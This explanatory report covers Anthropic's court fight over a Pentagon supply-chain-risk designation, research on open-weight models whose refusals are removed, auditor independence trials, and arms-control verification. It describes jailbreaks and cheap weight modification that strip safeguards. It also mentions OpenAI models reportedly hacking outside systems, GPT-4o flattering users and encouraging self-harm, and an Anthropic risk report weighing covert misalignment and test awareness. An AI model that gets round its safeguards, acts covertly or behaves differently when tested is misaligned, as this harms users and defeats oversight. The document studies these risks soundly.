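Hegseth had relied on two laws, and claims under one of them must go directly to the D.C. Circuit, as Lawfare explains. Anthropic therefore sued in both San Francisco and Washington on 9 March.

| | San Francisco (Judge Lin) | Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on military information systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
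| Other measures under review | Trump's ban on federal use, Hegseth's order to contractors | None |
| First ruling | Blocked the measures, 26 March | Declined to suspend the designation, 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September |
| Free speech | The government punished criticism | The Pentagon responded to a refused contract term |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | Anthropic had prompt notice and a fair chance to reply |

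The laws define the risk differently. Section 3252 concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system, and the Pentagon's instructions under it mentioned foreign intelligence services and terrorists. Judge Lin found that Anthropic did not fit this description. The 2018 law refers to "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, and a judge can more easily apply those words to an American supplier that means no harm. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the appeals court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's statements suggest that it had different threats in mind.

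Section 3252 also requires a written finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The file contained no discussion of what alternatives the Pentagon had considered, and the government conceded procedural errors.

Both rulings can stand because they rest on different statutes, but the same First Amendment applied in both courts, and the judges disagreed about free speech because they disagreed about the government's motive. Judge Lin pointed to the insults in the public announcements, the memo written afterwards, and the government's continued interest in working with Anthropic. In the earlier *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, she had described the case as touching on an important public debate. The appeals court's majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential (Reason, *Anthropic's "Supply Chain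 Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026).

The courts also differed in how willing they were to second-guess the military. When the appeals court declined to suspend the designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of military AI during a war. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces part of that order. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at the May hearing, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's loss of trust might be enough to justify the designation.

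In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026, No. 26-1049), Judge Katsas wrote the majority opinion, Judge Rao joined it, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In May, Henderson had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*). Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic, including one from retired senior officers and former service secretaries, and only Thayer's supported the government.

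Together, the rulings kept Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of contractors' work on those systems. Civilian agencies could use it again, and military contractors could do unrelated business with Anthropic.

### What rival suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns or would ever hold a veto over it. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. Altman said that this agreement, too, reflected human responsibility for the use of force and prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance.

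If so, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI much the same principles that it had punished Anthropic for insisting on. One explanation is that OpenAI's terms restate existing law and policy, so they would limit the military no further than "any lawful use" does. Another is that the quarrel had become personal or political. In a memo to staff that soon leaked, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and concluded that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic for not supporting Trump, for supporting AI regulation and for keeping its two limits. But the memo isn't neutral evidence, because Anthropic had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI.

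Some employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Their employers could see that a customer's demand for fewer limits had created an opening in the market. The race models predict that a firm will drop a constraint when a rival does, but here the pressure came from a buyer large enough to reward compliance and punish refusal.

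Despite the dispute, the government still wanted Anthropic's best technology. In April the company offered Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity capabilities, for defensive work. Judge Lin cited news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, were starting to use it. A supplier can more easily keep its limits when few others can match its product.

### After the September ruling

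Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* that the government was expected to appeal Judge Lin's ruling.

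CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. If the decision stands, other companies that want to sell to the Pentagon with usage limits will have to consider whether they could lose more than the contract by refusing to remove those limits.

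### Behind the published documents

A published framework records what a company promises, but its staff may do more or less than that. OpenAI disclosed in August that its earlier monitoring had not covered all the training and other activity in which its models used tools, which an outsider could not have learned from the framework. Basu mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The competitor clause requires a public announcement, but a manager who shortens a test because a rival is about to launch doesn't have to invoke it.

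The court files are better evidence because they contain emails that neither side wrote for publication, but they cover only what the parties disputed. They include the reasons Amodei gave the Pentagon for Anthropic's refusal, but not what its directors said about lost sales or the company's reputation with other customers. They also contain little about how the military used Claude. Anthropic's two limits were in force throughout, but the company could not see the prompts, so it could not directly check whether the military was keeping to them.

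## AI models with their refusals removed: what counts and tests show

Customers can negotiate Claude's contract terms but cannot alter its trained refusals. Developers of open-weight models give up that protection by publishing the weights, the billions of numbers that determine a model's answers. Anyone can then download the weights, run the model on their own computer and change it.

### Tricking a model and altering a copy

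Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for instructions on making explosives. The training teaches a model when to decline but mostly leaves its knowledge intact. A user can sometimes get past a refusal with a jailbreak, a prompt worded to trick the model into answering. A company that runs the model on its own servers can notice a jailbreak and block it.

A modified model answers a plainly worded request because someone has changed its weights. The change is permanent and is carried over to every copy of the file, and the original developer cannot see or reverse it. Commercial services also use separate filters to catch dangerous questions and answers, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people who run an open-weight model themselves can easily disable such filters.

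Removing a model's refusals is cheap and usually reduces its capability only slightly. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports a cost of about $1,200 for one flagship model.

### Sokhansanj's count and test

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) reports a search of Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" in models' names, tags and descriptions. By 9 September 2025, the search had found 8,608 repositories (folders that usually hold one model each) from 1,303 accounts. They made up less than half a percent of the more than 2 million models Hugging Face then hosted.

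Sokhansanj tested 20 of the modified models and 5 unmodified ones with 50 unsafe prompts. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average, and the unmodified models with 19.2%. One weakly trained model, which complied with 39%, raised the unmodified average, and the other four averaged about 14%. For requests such as phishing scripts, compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75%. Size made little difference, since some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as models five times as large.

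The AI model GPT-5 judged whether the models had complied, and it agreed with Sokhansanj's own judgement in 99.7% of 300 sampled cases, so the scoring is probably sound. The definition of "unsafe" is a bigger problem, because Sokhansanj drew on Chinese as well as European rules. The prompts ask for a methamphetamine recipe, but also for a poem praising Taiwan's sovereignty, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how often the models gave dangerous help. Partial answers also counted as compliance, and the test did not check whether the instructions would work.

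A keyword search misses modified models whose names don't contain the keywords, and this one may have included models with intact refusals because "roleplay" was a keyword. For the test, Sokhansanj favoured large, recent models from each family. That was a sensible way to cover the field, but it did not produce a random sample.

The 8,608 repositories had at least 43.1 million downloads in total, not much more than the 38.4 million of a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Five accounts supplied 60.6% of the downloads and twenty supplied 85.8%. The abstract attributes the 60% to the top 5% of providers, but the results attribute it to just five accounts. Download counts don't measure the number of users, because someone who starts a model on a fresh rented server each morning may add a download every day, while a hundred people who share one downloaded file add only one. Hugging Face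 also gave no figures for 837 of the repositories.

### Larger and later counts

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, trained software to identify models without safeguards from their ancestry, such as the models and training data their makers had used, rather than from their names. They tested 84 of the models it identified, which answered 69% of harmful prompts, compared with 23% for 22 models with safeguards. The gap of 46 percentage points is smaller than Sokhansanj's 61, but it is in the same direction despite different prompts and a different way of finding models, so the basic result looks solid.

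The total is less useful for measuring how often refusals are removed, because it includes models that never had refusals to remove. The most popular entry, with about 20 million downloads, is an ordinary Mistral model that its developer released without safety training. Many people who downloaded it were probably not looking for an uncensored model.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, found 3,471 original modified models and 8,164 compressed copies, which run on cheaper computers. Three accounts made 52% of the copies. An AI classifier sorted the repositories, and no human checked its accuracy.

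Simpler counts are made by searching for a label that makers attach to models altered by one popular method. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report from May, found more than 6,000 models with this label on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, and Guézennec (2026), in *IA sans censure (abliterated)*, give later figures.

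| Source | Date of count | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models that appear to lack safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories matching a list of keywords | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Originals, copies, mixtures and training data | 12,360 |
| WYSU | May 2026 | Models with one label | Over 6,000 |
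| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three labels | Over 6,500 |
| Guézennec | September 2026 | Models with one label | 8,159 |

These numbers don't form a trend, since each row counts something different. Even the tenfold rise since 2024 probably overstates the growth, because the label refers to a method that was new in 2024 and has since overtaken older ones. The rate at which people publish originals is a better guide. 10a Labs puts it at about 89 a month before November 2025, when an automated tool made removal much easier, and about 338 a month afterwards.

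### Who wants them

Makers advertise their models for sex and fiction far more often than for crime. Of the models that Lin and colleagues found, about 30% were advertised for sexual or other adult role-play, 20% for adult storytelling and 4% for offensive cybersecurity. The largest group, at 44%, was advertised as offering uncensored content, and a model could fall into several groups. Lin and colleagues class all of these uses as malicious, which is a harsh label for adults writing erotic fiction.

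Reviewers also disagree about how much of the software built on the models is malicious. Lin and colleagues examined 229 such programs on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and judged 14 (6%) malicious. 10a Labs found 1,643 programs, and its classifier labelled 25% explicitly malicious. The later figure may reflect a real increase, but 10a Labs also used a broad definition covering any content that exploits the lack of safeguards. The programs averaged about seven "stars", GitHub's mark of approval, so most probably have few users.

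Some users are tired of refusals that protect nobody. Security researchers have a more specific complaint. They may need a model to write an attack so they can test a network, but a cautious model can't tell them from criminals. Samuel Hunter, a terrorism researcher at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, told WYSU's NPR reporter that police could use a modified model to simulate terrorist attacks. The developer of one tool for removing refusals objected that a "very small set of entities" decides what AI may say.

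Privacy is a common reason for running a model at home, where no company can keep the conversation. But an unmodified open-weight model is just as private, so privacy better explains why people download a model than why they choose one with its refusals removed.

Criminals also want these models. NPR reported that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have asked an uncensored AI about the explosives needed to destroy a building, and that a member of a cybercrime forum recommended a tool for removing refusals to someone planning scam calls. Lin and colleagues searched 16,106 listings on three underground forums and found 32 that involved models without safeguards. They searched by model name, which sellers have good reason to hide, so the true number is probably higher.

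### Whether fewer refusals win customers

On 31 August 2026 a start-up called Abliteration launched a modified version of GLM-5.3, a powerful open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released that month. 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026) describes the apparent target as developers who find mainstream models such as Anthropic's Fable 5 too cautious. The start-up still blocks sexual content involving children and text about self-harm. The search terms embedded in its home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, include "claude refused prompt alternative", an attempt to reach customers just after a rival's model has refused their requests.

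Its competitors include Venice.ai, which commissioned its own modified model and sells access to it alongside mainstream ones, according to 10a Labs. Another is AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router*, which offers modified versions of GLM-5.3 and a DeepSeek model from several suppliers and lets customers compare prices. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for AI models.

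There is much less evidence of sales. Lin and colleagues studied an erotic role-play service with more than 14,000 active users and found 183 accounts that mentioned paying for it. If all 183 had paid the lowest price, $19.99, in the same month, the service would have earned about $3,700. Its true income is presumably larger, because few subscribers announce their subscriptions. But customers with the more expensive memberships, at up to $99.99, were paying extra for features and stronger mainstream models, including GPT-4. The service used its uncensored models for the cheaper tiers.

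None of this shows that a mainstream developer loses business by refusing too much. A company that wants fewer refusals for some tasks can buy a less restrictive model from a small supplier and use a mainstream model for everything else, as most of the services in Lin and colleagues' study did.

### Availability and actual harm

GLM-5.3 is openly available and has carried out cyberattacks in tests, but these results don't establish how much harm it has caused. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's security team in September, reports that the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts to attack known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders, succeeded in 56. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of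 GLM-5.3, and has a commercial interest in open models being seen as dangerous. But the research firm Irregular also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, a record for an openly available model.

GLM-5.3's original safeguards were weak. Fasano and colleagues got past them with simple tricks in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and the model complied every time once its refusals were removed. A modified copy is therefore only somewhat more convenient for an attacker than the original. The number of modified copies is a poor measure of danger when the original model's safeguards are this easy to bypass.

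By 6 October, more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert took this as an argument against banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence for his view, but a month is short, and victims can rarely tell which model helped write the code used against them. A model run on an attacker's own computer also leaves no records with its developer.

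The best-documented harm is synthetic child sexual abuse material. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making it. Sokhansanj left image generators out of the count, and Lin and colleagues covered only text, so the most thorough studies of modified models do not cover this harm.

We lack a measurement of how much a modified text model adds to what a criminal could do anyway. People have used ordinary chatbots, with their refusals intact, to plan mass violence, and much dangerous information can be found with a web search. Hunter has watched modified models respond cheerfully to bomb plans, and worries more about that encouragement than about the information. Such encouragement could plausibly persuade an isolated person, but no one has measured this effect yet.

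### What a host can remove

Hugging Face forbids models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but a model without refusals may not be designed for either. In early October the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same account still offered another altered GLM-5.3 in November, and that other makers were advertising models for cyberattacks. Hugging Face did not explain why it treated these models differently.

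Because downloads are concentrated among a few accounts, a host could affect most of the traffic by acting against them, but the effect might not last. Lin and colleagues found a third of their models on at least one of five other platforms, and 10a Labs reports that copies remain after an original is removed. A takedown makes a model harder to find, which may be enough to stop a curious teenager but won't stop a competent criminal.

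### Safeguards meant to survive release

Refusals are easy to remove because the model still has the knowledge it was trained to withhold. Some developers therefore try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training data, for example by removing texts useful for making biological weapons. A user who removes the refusals then gets little dangerous information. The Navy had a similar choice with the W88 warhead, which a less sensitive explosive would have made safer without relying on careful handling.

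Casper and colleagues review the results from 2025, which are mixed:

- Two teams found that filtering greatly reduced what models knew about dangerous biology. One of them, led by Kyle O'Brien, a co-author of the review, spent less than 1% of the computing power needed for training on the filtering.
- A third team tested one form of filtering on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and found it ineffective.
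- Filtering appears to work better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics, and it does not make general habits, such as refusing harmful requests or avoiding abusive language, more durable.

O'Brien's team also filtered out many harmless documents, and a model trained on less biology may be less useful to biologists. The problem is worse for hacking, because attacking a system takes largely the same knowledge as defending it, and a developer that filtered out that knowledge would have a weaker product for programmers. It is still unclear whether filtering can work for hacking at all. Larger models may also need more thorough filtering, since they learn more from each example and may infer missing facts from harmless ones.

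Developers can also train a model so that later changes are less likely to restore dangerous abilities. Casper and colleagues say that someone with enough data and further training can undo any such defence, so the realistic aim is to make removal more expensive. A safeguard that costs $100,000 to defeat would stop most people who can now remove one for $1,200, though a government could easily afford it.

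A developer can test how well a safeguard holds by attacking its own model before publishing the weights. It can also release the model in stages, first offering access through its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and still reverse the release.

### The argument over open release

Open weights let outsiders study a powerful model directly. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the best of its time. Open weights also spread power. Vonk, who usually argues for running models at home, values the fact that no supplier can withdraw such a model, raise its price or quietly change it. Customers could see the appeal whether they object to Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon or to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

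The same permanence is the main argument against open release. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and willing to encourage self-harm, it restored the previous version. It could not do that with gpt-oss, because people have already downloaded the weights. The safety of an open release also depends on its least careful user, and the developer will never learn who that is. According to 商傳媒, as of September 2026 a voluntary US framework for safety checks before release did not cover open models, and no federal policy required developers to build in safeguards.

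Defenders of openness reply that a dangerous ability will spread anyway. By the estimates Casper and colleagues cite, open models trail the best closed ones by roughly six to twelve months, and GLM-5.3 closed much of the gap in hacking faster than that. If withholding a model only delays the spread, the developer seems to give up influence for nothing. Tan's race model depends on the same belief about rivals.

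But a delay can be useful. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about four months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, and says defenders with early access used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That figure comes from the company that decided to limit access, and some of the flaws may still be unrepaired. Even so, defenders got a head start they would not have had if the model had been openly released in April, although a rival did catch up.

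## Verification: field experiments on auditors and the record of arms treaties

Anyone with a suitable computer can test whether a downloaded AI model still refuses dangerous requests. Most other safety constraints are inside a factory, a company or a barracks, so outsiders have to send an inspector. The organisation under inspection often chooses and pays the inspector.

The best evidence on whether this matters comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 a court ruling has required its more polluting factories to file a yearly audit by a private firm that they hire themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomised trial of a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

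### Auditors who depended on the polluter

The old system had strong safeguards on paper. An audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its licence for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the sample, cost around 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

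To find the true levels, the researchers sent independent engineers to measure the same pollutants at the same places. For particles in boiler smoke, the auditors had reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. The auditors had reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the engineers found only 19% in that range. A plant with a reading slightly below the limit passes without looking suspiciously clean.

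All 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat took part in the trial. The researchers randomly chose 233 for the new system in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
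- Engineers made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

Under the old system, the engineers found about 44 of every 100 readings over the limit, while the auditors reported about 15. Under the new one, the engineers found about 38 and the auditors reported about 33. False passes fell from about 29 to about 5 per 100 readings, or by roughly 80%. Lenient auditors weaken the deterrent effect of fines by making violations less likely to be detected.

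Better auditors don't explain the improvement. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a pass when someone other than the company it was auditing had assigned and paid it.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the drop, and the share of readings within the limit did not rise significantly. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator, which kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The estimate partly reflects a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it fell to about 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings.

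Every plant in the new system got all four parts together, so the trial can't show which part caused the effect. Reported pollution at these plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus contributed, but the researchers had not randomised its timing.

The reform also benefited from a regulator that used the information. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off water or power to about a tenth of the plants. Truthful reports would probably have changed little if it had never acted on them. The extra auditor's fee was only about $420 per audit, but research funds covered it, so the trial doesn't show whether factories would accept a levy to pay for it.

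### When inspectors compete for customers

American drivers who need an emissions test can often choose the garage that performs it. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities and found that garages with more competitors passed cars at higher rates. These garages were also more likely to lose the customers they failed. Drivers want to pass, so garages can compete for them by being lenient, and the researchers argue that leniency matters most where rules stop garages from competing on price.

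This was not an experiment, and districts with many garages may differ in other ways. But the lost customers fit the explanation well, and other research shows that testers had room to be lenient. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder studied a state that tightened its emission limits. More than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the rule changed, though the change itself could not have made their engines cleaner.

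Competition puts garages under the same pressure as the Gujarat auditors, because their next job depends on the verdict they give today. An inspected firm should therefore not be able to choose its inspector or change the fee. A government could assign inspectors at random, or auction each district to one testing company for several years, so that companies compete for the contract instead of for drivers.

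A government can also pick a lenient inspector. The aviation regulator's managers overruled their own experts on Boeing's behalf, even though Boeing was not their client. Re-checks by a separate body can therefore be useful, because they can expose weak inspectors no matter who appointed them. In the White House accord of September 2026, AI companies pledged to "partner with" independent auditors or evaluators, which suggests that each company will pick its own.

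### A missile treaty with inspectors and a germ weapons ban without them

Rival states have no common regulator to assign an auditor, so they have to bargain over what each may see. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty allowed each side to see an unusual amount. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it on 8 December 1987 to ban their countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by mid-1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them.

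Inspectors watched the destruction and visited former bases at short notice. Each side also stationed inspectors permanently outside one factory in the other's country. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk in Russia, still built a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked like that of the banned SS-20, so the Americans installed an X-ray machine to examine missile canisters as they left.

The inspections ended in May 2001, as the treaty provided. According to American intelligence, Russia began testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, in 2008. The United States made the accusation public in July 2014. Russia denied that the missile exceeded the range limit and accused the United States of violating the treaty. The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019, citing the Russian missile and complaining that China, which had never joined, could build such missiles without limit.

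American intelligence services detected Russia's new missile without inspectors, but Washington had no response that would make Moscow give it up, and five years of accusations did not work. As in the race models, even certain discovery deters little if the penalty is small. Continued inspections might not have prevented the treaty's collapse, because inspectors could visit only listed sites and Russia might have developed the missile elsewhere.

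The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since March 1975, has never had inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating may complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly expanded its germ weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian work. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and foreigners could not establish the cause until after President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

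Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating as well. He changed his mind only when he toured American sites in December 1991 and saw that the old programme, which President Richard Nixon had ended in 1969, was gone. The United States had kept to a constraint for more than twenty years without being able to convince its main rival that it was doing so. Soviet leaders might have continued their own programme anyway, but earlier visits would have removed one of their reasons.

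Inspectors would have found it hard to tell a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines from one that grows them for weapons. The two use much the same equipment, so the difference may lie in what the staff plan to do next.

### Why the ban on blinding lasers has held

In October 1995, governments added a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that bans lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It took effect in July 1998 and includes no inspections. A Chinese company had offered such a weapon, the ZM-87, for export in 1995, and the US Army had been developing a system that could damage eyes. The Pentagon cancelled the American project in October 1995. Nobody has since documented an army using blinding lasers as a regular weapon, although pilots have reported lasers aimed at them.

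The main reason is probably that the ban reduces military performance very little. An army that can see an enemy soldier well enough to blind him can usually shoot him, so the weapon adds little. The protocol also still allows armies to use lasers for measuring distance, guiding bombs and temporarily dazzling people, and it does not prohibit blinding as a side effect of legitimate laser use. Governments gave up a narrow class of weapon before their armed forces depended on it.

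Widespread use of blinding lasers would also be hard to hide, although a government could stockpile them in secret. A laser can leave characteristic burns on the retina, so a hospital treating wounded soldiers could recognise a campaign of blinding.

Neither condition applies well to autonomous weapons. Armies in Ukraine already gain an advantage from automated guidance, and inspectors can't tell from a crater whether a person or a program chose the target.

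Comparing these treaties is not a controlled test of inspections, because governments usually insist on them when they distrust each other and the weapon is valuable, and do without them when little is at stake. A treaty with inspectors therefore covers a harder case, and its collapse doesn't show that inspection failed.

### Leaving the landmine treaty

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines relies mainly on its members' own annual reports. Five members that border Russia left it after votes in their parliaments in 2025, with each withdrawal taking effect six months after formal notice:

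| Country | Parliament's vote | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 16 April 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 8 May 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 4 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 19 June 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 25 June 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

On 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. They wrote that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". On 1 April, Finland announced its decision to leave. Its government described Russia as a long-term danger to Europe but said that Finland faced no immediate military threat. Russia had never joined the treaty and was using mines on a large scale in Ukraine.

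Finland stayed out of the treaty until 2012 because mines are a cheap way to defend a border of about 1,340 kilometres. It then joined and destroyed more than a million of them. The Baltic states had belonged for about twenty years. So all five countries had long kept to a constraint that Russia, their neighbour, had never accepted. Russia was as free to use mines in 2025 as it had been before, but since 2022 these governments had come to think an invasion was more likely, and so that they might lose more by doing without mines.

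Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the mine ban treaty, arguing that the stigma against mines was worth preserving. Its border with Russia is under 200 kilometres long, so it had less to gain by leaving. Fear of a rival doesn't always end a one-sided constraint, but the countries with the longest or most exposed borders gave this one up.

Better inspection would not have kept the five countries in the treaty. Nobody had accused them of hiding mines, and inspectors can't report on a country that never signed. The five at least withdrew openly and gave other governments six months' warning. If the treaty had offered no legal way out, they might have broken it in secret instead.

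### What an inspector of human control would look for

Inspectors at Votkinsk looked for an object several metres long, but human control of a weapon leaves no such object to find. If a drone's software waits for an operator to approve each target, changing one setting might let it proceed without approval, and the drone would look and weigh the same.

An inspector who received a drone's software could compare it with an approved version, but the owner could install a different version an hour after the inspector left. Frequent updates are normal in wartime, so a change would not be suspicious in itself. A government would also hesitate to show a rival its software, because seeing it could help the rival fool the drone.

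A demonstration would prove little, because an army could easily require approval for every shot only on the day of a visit. Volkswagen's cars similarly ran their emission controls properly only when they detected an official test.

Much of the constraint lies in how a military uses the weapon. A headquarters can cut the time officers have to check each target without changing the machine. To detect this, an inspector would need staff rosters, orders and records of how long each decision took. The expert group that will draft an instrument on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028 will have to decide whether to ask for these records.

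### Logs, hardware checks and counts of computing power

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armed forces keep a sealed record of each attack, including what the operator saw and ordered. A computer would calculate a short code from the record, and the state would deposit only the code with an international body. If another state alleged an illegal attack, the accused state could open that one record. Inspectors would recalculate the code, which would not match the deposited one if anyone had altered even a single character of the record.

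This protects secrets fairly well because most records stay closed, but it can't stop a state from recording false information at the start or leaving out an attack. It also works poorly for a drone that flies its last few hundred metres without a radio link and then explodes, because everything it recorded on the way is lost. The control station would still have the operator's last order, which is the most important part of the record.

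Rival states have not tried such logs for autonomous weapons. The closest precedent is the 1991 START treaty on long-range nuclear missiles, under which the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, gave each other recordings of the data their missiles transmitted during test flights. But test flights are rare and the other side can anticipate them, while a drone unit may make dozens of attacks a day.

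Hardware could make a constraint harder to change. A weapon might have a separate circuit that, much like a permissive action link, keeps it from firing without a coded signal from the operator. Inspectors could seal the circuit and check the seal later. Britain and Norway have tested a technique that would help keep weapon details secret during inspections. From 2007 their specialists developed a device that measured a sealed radioactive object, standing in for a warhead, and showed only whether it passed. The two governments were friendly and the object was a dummy, so the trials tested the equipment more than the willingness of rival governments to accept inspections.

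For AI developers, the most measurable input is computing power. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, on chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 90 days, needs

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 32,000 chips

At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, the chips would draw about 45 megawatts. An inspector could find a site of that size from its power supply and count the chips. Establishing what the chips are doing is harder. Researchers have suggested having them save occasional snapshots of a model during training, so that an inspector could later repeat a small part of the run and compare the result.

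Governments have tried only the simplest version, which relies on companies' own reports. An American executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had built optional software that could estimate which country a chip was in. This helps to catch smugglers but does not show how the owner uses the chip. None of these methods covers drones, whose targeting software can run on a computer the size of a credit card.

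### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

AI companies have gone further than armies in giving outsiders access. Anthropic's safety framework commits it to regular risk reports, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, argues among other things that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. The report's reasons are that the models probably can't do much in secret, that they are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, and that Anthropic's monitoring would probably limit the damage if they did. The limitations it lists include that models may have stronger covert abilities than the company believes, and may notice more often than it thinks when they are being tested.

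METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published its assessment of this argument on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any passage, but it cut nothing, and the reviewers say its comments did not change their conclusions.

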